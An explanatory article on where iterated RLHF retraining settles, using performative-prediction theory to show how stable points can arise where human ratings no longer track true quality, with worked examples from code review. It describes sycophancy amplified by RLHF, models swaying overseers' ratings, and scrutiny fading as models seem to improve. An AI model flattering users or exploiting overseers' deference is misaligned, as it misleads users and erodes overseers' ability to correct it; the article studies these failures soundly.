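# Stable retraining points where human feedback no longer tracks quality

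## What is a stable point when a model is retrained on human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People rate or compare the outputs, developers fit a second model to predict those judgements, and they then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant remedy for an untuned language model's tendency to reproduce whatever patterns were in its training text, including harmful ones.

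Developers usually retrain a model on human feedback more than once. They release a model, collect ratings of its outputs, and train again, so each model helps to create the data for the next. It produces the outputs being rated, and the raters have been working with it, which may have changed how closely they look and what they count as good. This process can reach a *stable point*, where retraining a model on the data it brings about gives the same model back. The term is neutral and doesn't imply that the model is good. The idea comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory about predictions that alter what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the name to the philosophers' "performative utterance", a statement such as "I promise" that carries out an act.

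### The loop

Suppose a software company uses an assistant that drafts code changes. A programmer there acts as the *overseer*, meaning a person whose ratings, approvals or corrections the developers use to train or release the model. A request comes in, say to log users out after ten idle minutes. One turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The assistant writes two drafts of the change.
2. The overseer reads both and picks the better one. (A click of approval or a mark out of ten would serve as well; "rating" covers all of these.)
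3. From many such choices the developers fit a *reward model*, which takes a request and a draft and returns a score.
4. The developers train the assistant to write drafts that the reward model scores highly.
5. The company deploys the new assistant, and the overseer's next ratings are of its drafts.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. In the version that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out, the chance that the overseer prefers draft $a$ to draft $b$ depends only on the gap between their scores $R$:

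$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(b)-R(a)\big)}$$

When two drafts have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred by an overseer. If one draft scores a point higher, its chance is 73 per cent, and with a two-point lead it is 88. The reward model is fitted by finding the scores that make the overseers' actual choices as likely as possible. In step 4 the assistant's reward is the score minus a penalty for drifting far from where its training began, because the reward model was trained only on the earlier kind of draft and its scores become unreliable on others. The other common remedy is to collect fresh ratings of the new drafts, which is why the loop is repeated.

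*True quality* is how good a draft is by the standard the ratings stand in for. Here, that means the logout works, nothing else breaks, and the next programmer can follow the code. The loop never uses true quality directly, so it affects retraining only through what the overseer notices.

Real retraining loops run at very different speeds. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of its typing-suggestion model throughout the day, training them on which suggestions users accept or reject. It says most other providers use static datasets or paid raters and release a model every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports intervals of as little as five hours between versions of Composer, Cursor's coding agent.

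### Stable points and optimal points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave such loops their standard mathematical form. Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of a model and $z=(x,y)$ denotes one data point. In the example, $x$ is a request together with a draft, and $y$ is the overseer's rating. Ordinary learning theory assumes a single, unchanging source of data. The paper replaces it with a *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of the data that appear once $\theta$ is in use. One can read $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ as the result of an intervention that sets the deployed model to $\theta$.

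Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss, the size of the model's error on a data point. Write $\bar\ell(\theta',\theta)$ for the average loss of a model $\theta$ on data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$, the data that appear while $\theta'$ is in use. Retraining, or *repeated risk minimisation*, is the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \bar\ell(\theta_t,\theta).$$

Each model is the best fit to data collected under its predecessor. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to data collected under itself:

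$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \bar\ell(\theta_{PS},\theta).$$

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data which that other model would itself bring about:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \bar\ell(\theta,\theta).$$

Stability and optimality differ only in the first argument of $\bar\ell$, the model that brings the data about. A test for stability compares models on fixed data, while in a test for optimality the data change with each candidate model.

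Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin, and the coin translates easily into approvals. Some drafts arrive with an automated test ($x=+1$) and some without ($x=-1$). The overseer approves a draft with probability $\tfrac12+\mu x+\beta\theta x$, while the model predicts $\tfrac12+\theta x$. Here $\mu$ is a leaning towards tested code that the overseer has anyway, and $\beta$ is the *feedback strength*, which measures how far ratings move towards the deployed model's own scores. (Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, builds a general theory on the same split between a part of the rating that does not depend on the model and a part that does.)

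With $\mu=0.2$ and $\beta=0.2$, repeated retraining moves a model that starts at $\theta=0$ to 0.20, then 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable point $\mu/(1-\beta)=0.25$. The optimal point is $\mu/(1-2\beta)$, or one third. There the model forecasts approval for 83 per cent of tested drafts, but the overseer approves only 77 per cent. Its average squared error is still slightly smaller than at the stable point (0.183 against 0.188), because its scores push the approval rate further from 50 per cent, which makes approvals easier to predict.

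*Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), calls this *steering* and contrasts it with *learning*, which means fitting the data as they currently stand. Retraining is only learning, since each round takes the current data as given. It can still shift the overseer, whose leaning towards tested code was 0.20 before any model was introduced and is 0.25 at the stable point, though no one aimed for that change.

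A new assistant can change which drafts come up for review, and it may also change the rating a given draft receives. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) studies the case where only the outcomes, here the ratings, change. The approvals example fits this case because the mix of drafts never changed. A change in the overseer's habits or tastes fits it too.

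The distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. This simplification fits people poorly, since a programmer who has spent a year with a reliable assistant probably reviews its work differently from one on the first day. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an extension by Brown and colleagues in which the response builds up over time. Retraining still converges in this setting under a suitably generalised assumption about how strongly the data react. For questions about where a retraining loop ends up, it is reasonable to read $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ as the ratings that overseers give once they have got used to $\theta$.

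### When retraining settles

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts defeat themselves, because people act on them. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 with an argument that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell. Let $R(p)$ be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes $p$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, so there is a self-consistent forecast, one that comes true after publication. This doesn't guarantee that repeated retraining will reach such a forecast.

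Perdomo and colleagues give a sufficient condition for arrival, which involves three quantities. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ bounds how strongly the data react: if two models lie a distance $d$ apart, the data they induce lie at most $\varepsilon d$ apart. (The distance between data distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one heap of probability into the other.) The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The *smoothness* $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. If

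$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L},$$

then there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any start, with

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\right)^{t}\|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|.$$

To see why retraining converges, take two models a distance $d$ apart and retrain each on its own data. The two data sets differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most $L\varepsilon d$. Because each loss has curvature at least $\gamma$, that difference in slope can move the minimum by at most $L\varepsilon d/\gamma$. The retrained models are therefore at most $(\varepsilon L/\gamma)\,d$ apart. If the ratio $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is below one, they are closer than before, which makes retraining a contraction, and repeated rounds bring every starting model toward the same stable point. A ratio of one half brings the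 distance below a thousandth of its original size in ten rounds. In the approvals example the ratio is $\beta$, which is why the numbers settled so fast.

Informally, retraining settles when people react weakly to changes in the model compared with how strongly a given set of ratings determines it.

If any one of the assumptions is dropped, retraining can loop without ever settling. Suppose overseers reject everything when the model predicts an approval rate of one half or more, and approve everything when it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. With a finite number of ratings, the same theory guarantees only that the model ends up in a small region around the stable point, so a real model "stops changing" only approximately. For full retraining, even this guarantee requires the sensitivity to stay below half the previous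 limit.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports work by Anagnostides and colleagues showing that, above the limit, finding a stable model can be PPAD-hard even where one exists, which means that no efficient general method is known. The paper avoids this problem by letting the developer deploy models at random from a mixture. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on average over the data the mixture produces. Such mixtures are available however erratically people react.

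### Iterated RLHF as a case of this

Wolf and colleagues explain in an appendix how repeated rounds of RLHF fit these definitions. The model in the formulas is the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, and $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ is the distribution of requests and drafts that results from training the assistant against $\phi$. A reward model is stable if it stays the same after the assistant is optimised against it, the resulting drafts are rated, and the reward model is refitted to those ratings. It is then as accurate as a model of its kind can be on the drafts that the assistant learned to write in pursuit of its scores.

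The convergence theorem probably does not cover the loop in practice. The usual algorithm for step 4, proximal policy optimisation, can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the assistant, which violates the theorem's sensitivity assumption. Suppose two ways of writing the logout change score 2.00 and 2.01. Training that strongly optimises the score favours the higher one, and a shift of 0.02 in one score can reverse the preference. The penalty for drift reduces the resulting jump but does not rule it out. The theorem also assumes strong convexity, which does not hold for neural networks in general. Iterated RLHF may still settle, but the theorem does not guarantee it, so evidence that a particular loop has settled has to come from observing it.

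Their experiments, in which the reward model came closer to its target over four rounds without fully reaching it, differ from the running example because a larger, frozen reward model stood in for the human raters. The drafts could change from round to round, but the standard for judging them could not. With human overseers, both can change, so the data points in $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ have to include the ratings as well as the drafts.

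A version of the theory also applies to the assistant itself. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, define a stable policy as one that is optimal in the environment its own deployment creates, where deployment can change both rewards and dynamics. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that deploying a random mixture, which is enough to ensure stability in prediction, can fail to do so in reinforcement learning.

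### Unchanged, predictive, and right about quality

If a model no longer changes when it is retrained, we can conclude, with a qualification, that it predicts its ratings well. That does not support the further conclusion that the model is right.

Developers can check whether a model has stopped changing by collecting ratings under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether the refitted model beats the current one on those ratings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there contain no evidence against the model. It is much harder to find out whether a quite different model would have done better after its own deployment, because the data needed to tell don't exist until somebody deploys it.

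By definition, a stable model predicts the ratings it induces at least as well as any other model of the same kind would. However, Perdomo proves that a predictor can be stable and match the odds of every outcome it brings about, yet explain none of the variation in those outcomes and have the worst possible loss among all the alternatives. For example, a forecaster who gives every coin in a series of fair coins a 50 per cent chance of heads matches the odds exactly. But if the coins are fair only because of the forecasts, some other forecast would have made them easier to predict.

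Stability does not imply that a model is right about true quality. The formulas contain drafts, ratings and a loss that compares scores with ratings, but no term for quality. Every theorem above would still hold if the overseers rewarded long variable names. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for a well-behaved loss, stable and optimal points lie close together when sensitivity is low, but that result also concerns the error in predicting ratings.

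Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to affirm what a user already believes, is a concrete case. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a bias in people's preferences passes into the learned reward, and how optimising against that reward then strengthens the behaviour. If a programmer writes "I think the bug is in the login page" and raters tend to prefer drafts that patch the login page, a reward model that scores those drafts higher predicts the ratings correctly, even though the bug may be somewhere else.

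So whether more feedback could put the model right depends on whether the feedback *tracks quality*, and that phrase needs an exact meaning. Let $q$ be a draft's true quality, and let $m$ stand for everything the model does to the overseer: the score or self-assessment that the overseer sees, the trust built up over months, the standards picked up from reading its code. Let $r(q,m)$ be the rating the overseer would give on average. Feedback tracks quality if, for the same $m$,

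$$q' > q \;\Rightarrow\; r(q',m) > r(q,m).$$

If the model's influence on the overseer were held fixed, a better draft would get a better rating. An *uninformative stable point* is a stable point at which $r$ barely changes when $q$ does.

Without the condition on $m$, ordinary statistics can mislead. Average ratings may rise from one round to the next because the drafts improve or because the overseer has become more generous, and the average is the same either way. A high correlation between ratings and quality can also mislead. Suppose the assistant labels each of 100 drafts "ready" or "not ready" and is correct about 90 of them, and the overseer simply copies the labels. The overseer's ratings are then also correct for 90 drafts. But if someone improved or damaged a draft without changing its label, its rating would stay the same. The ratings also repeat the assistant's mistakes on the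 other ten drafts, so they give the next round of training no information for correcting those mistakes.

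## Can a stable point exist where feedback says nothing about quality?

An overseer who copies the assistant's labels is an extreme case. Most overseers presumably mix what they find out for themselves with what the model suggests. Hardt works with a formula that shows where retraining ends up for each mixture. When a model with scores $h$ is in use, the average rating of a draft $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \alpha f^*(x) + \beta h(x).$$

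Here $f^*$ is the *stable signal*, the part of the rating that would be the same whichever model the developers had deployed. Its strength is $\alpha$, and the feedback strength is $\beta$, as in the coin example. Hardt illustrates the formula with watch time on a video platform. People watch good videos for longer, but they also watch what the platform displays prominently, which is whatever it predicts they will watch for a long time. In the code example, $f^*(x)$ could be what the overseer learns by running the draft, and $h(x)$ could be a confidence score shown next to the draft.

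Suppose for now that the stable signal is true quality. If a draft's quality rises by one unit while the displayed scores stay fixed, its average rating rises by $\alpha$. So $\alpha$ measures how well the feedback tracks quality, and a stable point is uninformative when $\alpha$ is at or near zero.

### The fixed point

Under squared error, the best prediction for any kind of draft is the average of its ratings. Retraining therefore gives

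$$f_{t+1}(x) = \alpha f^*(x) + \beta f_t(x).$$

This holds separately for every kind of draft. It doesn't matter if the new assistant writes some kinds more often than the old one did, provided that every kind still turns up for rating. For $\beta \neq 1$ there is exactly one stable point:

$$f_{PS} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\, f^*.$$

Subtracting this from the update gives $f_t - f_{PS} = \beta^t (f_0 - f_{PS})$, so the loop settles if $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1. A negative $\beta$ describes overseers who give lower ratings to whatever the model scores highly. Hardt shows that yes-or-no approvals follow the same rule when the two terms act on the log-odds of approval and the developers fit them with logistic regression. Bradley–Terry comparisons also follow it, with the difference between two drafts' scores in place of a single score.

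The stable point can be right even when the model influences the feedback far more than the overseer's own judgment does. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, study a version in which the weights on people's own view and on the forecast add up to one, so their own view counts for less as the forecast sways them more. If people lean towards the forecast and the system starts at rest, a developer who predicts the latest average causes no shift. In Hardt's notation, this is $\alpha = 1-\beta$, and the stable point is $f^*$. An overseer who puts 95 per cent of the weight on the assistant's score and 5 per cent on her own inspection still ends up, after enough rounds, with a model that agrees with the inspection. The approval rate did shift in the coin example because the influence there was added to the overseer's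 own leaning without displacing any of it.

The larger shifts that Tsoy and colleagues find under positive feedback come from developers who steer, as at the optimal point of the coin example. If most drafts would win approval without any forecast, and the forecast's weight is at least one half, then predicting that every draft will win approval gives the smallest error.

### No stable signal

If $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the update becomes $f_{t+1} = f_t$, so every model is a stable point, including one that prefers broken code. A stable point can therefore exist where feedback carries no information about quality, at least in this setup.

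With a finite number of ratings, such a loop drifts. Suppose ratings scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1, and overseers rate each kind of draft 25 times per round. Each refit then adds a random error of about 0.2 that later ratings don't correct. After 100 rounds, the accumulated error is typically about 2.

If $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, the scores shrink towards zero. At $\beta = 0.8$, they fall to about a tenth of their original size after ten rounds. Since every score shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of the drafts stays the same until the gaps are smaller than the sampling error. Eventually all drafts have the same score, so the reward model is of no use for training.

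A very small shift can determine where such a loop settles. To prove the result about predictors that match the odds but explain nothing, Perdomo uses an outcome whose probability equals the published forecast, shifted one percentage point towards one half. A forecaster who starts at 90 per cent and retrains reaches 50 per cent after forty rounds and stays near it. The average squared error there is about 0.25, the largest possible in this example, whereas a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent would have had an error of 0.01.

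Stable points of this kind also aren't rare. To get the stable mixtures in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, developers only need a no-regret algorithm, one whose long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. A uniform random mixture of all the versions they deployed is then approximately stable, even if the overseers ignore quality.

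Conversely, a model can end up ranking the drafts correctly without ever reaching a stable point. When $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha > 0$, the scores grow by $\alpha f^*$ in every round, so they never settle, but their ranking eventually matches the stable signal.

### A weak signal

When $\alpha$ is small but positive and $\beta$ is below one, the stable point has the right ranking, but each rating carries almost no information about quality. Suppose two drafts differ by half a unit in quality, and the ratings have the same scatter as before. At $\alpha = 0.5$, their average ratings differ by 0.25, and the developers need 128 ratings of each draft before that difference is twice its standard error. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the difference is 0.025, and they need 12,800. The number of ratings needed is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$.

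When the weights add up to one, the predecessor's scores have a weight of 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.05$, so repeated retraining in effect averages the ratings over many rounds. Each round then needs about eight times as many ratings as at $\alpha = 0.5$, rather than a hundred times as many. But an error in the scores takes 13 or 14 rounds to halve, compared with one round at $\alpha = 0.5$.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves general bounds on how well a model generalises when its predictions change the people it learns from. It describes a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, and the hundredfold increase is a simple instance of this. The worst case it considers is worse than a weak signal, because the people in the sample act as predicted while the wider population acts against the predictions. Something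 close to this could happen if a panel of regular raters has got used to the assistant and customers haven't.

### Uneven influence

So far the model has swayed overseers equally on every draft. This is doubtful. A programmer can see at a glance whether a button has moved, but may well take the assistant's word about a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of two processes. Hardt allows for this by letting the influence depend on the draft. Write $s(x)$ for the stable part of the rating and $\beta(x)$ for the influence on draft $x$. The stable point is then

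$$f_{PS}(x) = \frac{s(x)}{1-\beta(x)},$$

which need not rank drafts as the stable signal does.

Suppose draft A has $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Draft B is half as good, with $s = 0.5$, but is in an area where overseers defer much more, with $\beta = 0.8$. If both scores start at zero, retraining changes them as follows:

| Round | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
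| 3 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Stable point | 1.25 | 2.50 |

The worse draft overtakes the better one in the fourth round and ends with twice its score. A developer who checked the ranking after each of the first three rounds would have found it correct.

This stable point is wrong, but it is still informative by the definition used here. If someone improves draft B while the displayed scores stay fixed, its rating rises by the full amount of the improvement.

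Uneven influence does this damage only when it adds to the overseer's own view. If it displaces that view, so that $s(x) = (1-\beta(x))\,q(x)$ for a draft of quality $q$, the stable point is $q(x)$ for every draft, however unevenly the model sways people. A programmer who skips a check and uses the displayed score instead is displacing her own view, while one who checks as carefully as ever and then gives extra credit for a confident score is adding to hers. The algebra doesn't show which case is more typical.

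### How a weak signal can win

Hardt draws an optimistic conclusion from the model. Earlier theory guaranteed convergence only if the model's influence on the data was small. His theorems guarantee it even when that influence is many times larger than the stable signal, as long as the developers control the scores in one of two ways.

Adding a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$ to the loss discourages large scores. The update becomes $(\alpha f^* + \beta f_t)/(1+\delta)$, the stable point becomes $\alpha f^*/(1+\delta-\beta)$, and the loop converges whenever $|\beta| < 1+\delta$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, the scores grow roughly fivefold each round if there is no penalty. With $\delta = 10$, they settle at one sixtieth of $f^*$, and the distance to that point more than halves each round. The scores are then far too small, but they still rank the drafts by the stable signal, and step 4 of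 the loop mostly depends on that ranking. Such penalties are normally used to prevent overfitting, but here the penalty limits the scores' influence on people by keeping the scores small.

Alternatively, the developers can rescale the scores to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Let $\varphi_t$ be the angle between the scores and the stable signal when one treats both as vectors, so that zero degrees means the same ranking in the same proportions. Then, unless the first model's scores are the exact reverse of the stable signal,

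$$\tan\frac{\varphi_t}{2} \le \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{t} \tan\frac{\varphi_0}{2}.$$

In Hardt's example, a click depends 90 per cent on the platform's own display ranking and 10 per cent on the item's quality, which gives a factor of 0.9 per round. A model that starts at a right angle to the stable signal comes within ten degrees of it in at most 24 rounds. Twenty-four rounds take five days at the five-hour intervals reported for Cursor's coding agent, and six years at one release a quarter. If the click depends 99 per cent on the ranking and 1 per cent on quality, the bound is about 240 rounds.

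The theorem requires $\alpha > 0$. If $\alpha = 0$, rescaling undoes the shrinking that would otherwise flatten the scores, and every ranking becomes stable again.

This is a strong mathematical result, and it rules out the simple argument that heavy influence must stop feedback from tracking quality. Whether it is reassuring about overseers depends on what the stable signal consists of, how evenly the influence is spread, and which drafts people still rate.

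### What the stable signal contains

Hardt offers the intrinsic quality of an item as an example of a stable signal. The theorems require only that the signal not depend on the model, and a fixed bias satisfies that as well as quality does. Suppose overseers have a lasting fondness for long drafts, and the average rating is

$$0.05\,q + 0.20\,\ell + 0.75\,h,$$

where $\ell$ measures length. Retraining settles at $0.2q + 0.8\ell$. A draft that is one unit better and half a unit shorter than its rival ends up 0.2 points behind. Retraining has filtered out the model's influence, as promised, and what remains is mostly a taste for length.

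*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that RLHF also commonly assumes people have a stable signal, with a fixed probability of preferring one response to another for a given request. A shift in the raters' own state can account for the same choices, but the datasets usually record only the request, the two responses and the choice.

Hardt's theory allows the stable signal to change over time. If the signal changes and then settles, penalised retraining follows it to its final value. If it fades, for instance because overseers check less over time, rescaled retraining can stop far short of the original signal's direction. For example, if $\beta$ stays at 0.9 while $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and halves every round, a model that starts at a right angle to the original signal turns to about 77 degrees from it and stays there.

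### When the remedies meet uneven influence

The main theorems also assume that the model sways people equally on all drafts. Hardt's extension of the rescaling theorem allows uneven influence, but only if applying that influence to the stable signal keeps the scores in the same proportions. Influence of 0.2 on draft A and 0.8 on draft B violates this condition, because it turns their scores of 1 and 0.5 into 0.2 and 0.4. If the stable parts of their scores are a tenth as large (0.1 and 0.05) and the developers rescale after every round, draft B settles at more than six times the score of draft A. When the stable signal is weak and influence is uneven, rescaled retraining drifts towards the drafts on which overseers are most easily swayed.

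In the original example of A and B, any penalty $\delta$ above 0.4 puts the better draft back on top, because smaller scores sway the overseer less. The same penalty can cause an error when the influence displaces the overseer's view. Suppose one draft has quality 1, $\beta = 0.8$ and a stable part of 0.2, while another has quality 0.5, $\beta = 0.2$ and a stable part of 0.4. Without a penalty, retraining ranks them correctly, at 1 and 0.5, but any penalty above 0.4 reverses the ranking. A penalty that corrects the ranking under one kind of influence can therefore reverse it under the other, so a developer has to know how overseers are being swayed before choosing it.

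### Drafts that nobody rates

The derivation of the fixed point requires overseers to keep rating every kind of draft. RLHF works against this because overseers rate the drafts the assistant writes, and step 4 trains it to stop writing those that score badly.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study models that get labels only for the cases they accept. Their main application is lending, where a bank must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant repays. They prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the correct one as the range of permitted models allows, even if the model influences no one.

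Their example can be restated for code review. Suppose every draft is good, and nine in ten are small edits while one in ten is a rewrite. The model has a single adjustable number $\theta$, between zero and some limit. It gives rewrites a score of $\theta$ and edits a score of $-\theta$, where a score of zero means a 50 per cent chance of being good. If overseers rate everything, the best setting is $\theta = 0$, since raising it lowers the scores of nine drafts in ten. Suppose instead that overseers see only drafts that score zero or more. Once $\theta$ is positive, they see only rewrites, all of them good, so retraining pushes $\theta$ up to its limit. If the limit is 5, the model gives each edit a chance of less than 1 per cent of being good. The next batch of ratings again covers only rewrites, so retraining keeps $\theta$ at its limit.

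In this example, the model doesn't sway the overseers, and their feedback tracks quality perfectly on every draft they see.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a repair in which the developer sets lower and upper limits on each unrated case's chance of a good outcome, then trains against the worst case in that range. They prove that the resulting models stay within a bounded distance of the stable point that retraining on fully labelled data would have reached. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round, the method came closer to that point over 400 rounds than retraining on accepted applicants did. A doubly robust estimator, a standard correction for missing data, diverged.

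The developer uses similar rated cases to set limits on the unrated ones, so it needs to know how quickly outcomes change as cases become less similar. It can't learn this from accepted cases alone when a fixed threshold decides who is accepted. An appendix to the paper estimates this rate from a small set of applicants accepted at random. For an assistant, overseers could similarly rate some drafts picked without regard to their scores. Those ratings would fill the gaps, but the target would still be the stable point of the fully rated loop, which includes any influence the model has on the overseers.

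### How much fresh data is enough

Another safeguard is to mix in data that the model has not shaped. Hardt analyses this for language models that train partly on text from their predecessors, and the arithmetic is the same for approvals if some overseers are free of the model's influence and the rest copy it. Let $1-\lambda_t$ be the share of fresh data in round $t$. Each round multiplies the distance between the model and the fresh source by $\lambda_t$. The distance goes to zero if some round uses only fresh data, or else exactly when

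$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\lambda_t) = \infty,$$

that is, when the fresh shares add up to infinity.

A constant share of 10 per cent meets the condition and removes nine tenths of the initial error in 22 rounds. The share may also shrink, if it does so slowly. Shares of a half, a third, a quarter and so on still add up to infinity, and they leave 1 per cent of the error after 99 rounds. But if the developers start with 10 per cent and halve the share each round, because fresh ratings are expensive and the model seems to be doing well, the shares add up to only 20 per cent, and about 81 per cent of the initial error remains however long they continue.

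Keeping old data makes the condition harder to exploit. If the developers add each batch to a single pool, and 10 per cent of each batch is fresh, the error falls roughly as $t^{-0.1}$. Cutting the error tenfold then takes ten billion times as many rounds as have already passed. The error falls this slowly because the fresh data in each batch must outweigh a growing pool that already matches the current model.

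All of this presupposes that the fresh source is correct and that somebody can still supply it.

### Tastes that follow the drafts

In Hardt's formula, the model shifts the rating of each draft towards its own score. A model can also shift what people like in general. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a loop where this happens. The model produces several candidates, and a user is more likely to pick one that matches their current taste. The developers retrain the model on the picks, and the user's taste then moves a step towards the average of what the new model produces.

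If the developers train only on these picks, every output is a stable point, where the model produces only that output and the user's taste has come to match it exactly. The pull towards such a point has been called "winner lock-in". Quality affects the feedback only if it is among the features that the user's taste responds to.

For two clearly distinct styles, two candidates per pick and a moderate setting for how sharply users discriminate, their theorem about lock-in applies only if the model already uses one style more than 95 per cent of the time. With just two equally distinct styles, a short argument shows lock-in without that requirement. Say both the model and the overseer lean slightly towards heavily commented code. Commented drafts then make up a larger share of the winners than of the candidates, so the next model writes more of them. The overseer's taste moves the same way,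 and neither lean ever reverses, so the process can't settle until the other style has vanished. Either style would have won if it had been slightly ahead at the start.

The paper also shows that if the user sees the same features in two outputs, the user's picks can't distinguish the outputs, and any split between the two is stable. Suppose one output is a logout change that works and the other looks identical in review but fails under load. A model that writes the working version nine times in ten and a model that writes it once in ten are both stable, however many picks users make.

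Wei and colleagues also prove that enough fixed reference data in every round leaves only one equilibrium, which the loop reaches from any starting point. The amount needed may be large, since at the moderate setting their general bound guarantees convergence of the model's side of the loop only if users' picks make up less than 1 per cent of the training data. The true threshold is probably much less strict, because the bound overstates the effect sixfold even when users pick at random. In Hardt's result for mixtures, by contrast, any constant share of fresh data is enough, because people's tastes don't change and the model-made data aren't selected.

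### Three kinds of stable point

The cases differ in whether the model ranks drafts correctly and in whether a better draft would get a better rating.

| Stable point | How it arises | Would a better draft get a better rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Right and informative | Quality is the stable signal and $\alpha$ is well above zero; influence is even, or only displaces the overseer's view; people rate every kind of draft | Yes |
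| Right by luck, uninformative | Overseers copy the model ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$), and the model was right to begin with | No |
| Wrong and stable | Overseers copy a model that was wrong; or influence adds unevenly; or a fixed bias dominates the stable signal; or some drafts go unrated | No if overseers copy, otherwise yes for the drafts they rate |

A loop with a small positive $\alpha$ belongs in the top row because its ratings pull the model towards quality, but with a realistic number of ratings it may behave like a loop in the middle row.

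The last column matters for repairing the model. Where ratings still respond to quality, the data contain the information needed to correct the model, and developers could in principle extract it by modelling the bias or the influence, or by sending out the missing drafts. Where overseers copy, more ratings of the same kind don't help, even if the model starts out correct. Suppose an update to a software library breaks the assistant's logout code. Overseers who copy the assistant's label go on approving the code, and further retraining leaves the model unchanged.

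## Do overseers check less as the model seems to improve?

An overseer who copies the assistant's labels probably checked them at first. A programmer may run every draft in her first month with an assistant, but only skim the drafts by the sixth month because so few were wrong. Retraining could therefore itself lead to a stable point where ratings carry little information. Careful ratings improve the model, the better model makes careful rating seem like a waste of time, and later rounds of retraining use the less careful ratings.

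*Scrutiny* is the effort an overseer puts into checking, measured by the probability $e$ that she catches an error when there is one. It plays the same role as $\alpha$, the weight of the stable signal, did in the last section. If she rejects the drafts in which she catches an error and approves the rest, correcting a faulty draft raises its chance of approval from $1-e$ to 1, a gain of $e$. At $e=0$, faulty and correct drafts get the same rating.

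### A model of fading scrutiny

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published study. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that contain an error. In each round the overseer catches errors in a share $p\,e$ of the drafts. She never sees $p$ itself, so she takes the errors she caught for all the errors there were, and sets her scrutiny for the next round accordingly:

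$$e_{t+1} = \min(1,\; 20\,p_t e_t).$$

If she catches errors in 5 per cent of drafts or more, she goes on checking at full strength. If she catches them in 1 per cent, she drops to a fifth of that. Retraining removes half of the errors she caught, so

$$p_{t+1} = p_t\,(1-0.5\,e_t).$$

Starting from an error rate of 10 per cent and full scrutiny, the loop runs like this:

| Round | True error rate | Scrutiny | Caught errors |
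|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 0.5 | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.94% | 0.125 | 0.12% |
| 6 | 0.88% | 0.023 | 0.02% |
| Much later | 0.87% | near 0 | near 0 |

Over five rounds, the number of errors the overseer catches falls by a factor of nearly 500, while the true error rate falls by a factor of 11 and then stalls near 0.87 per cent. Up to round 3 she catches every error, so her count is right. From round 4 the count falls partly because the model makes fewer errors and partly because she checks less, but she attributes the whole drop to fewer errors.

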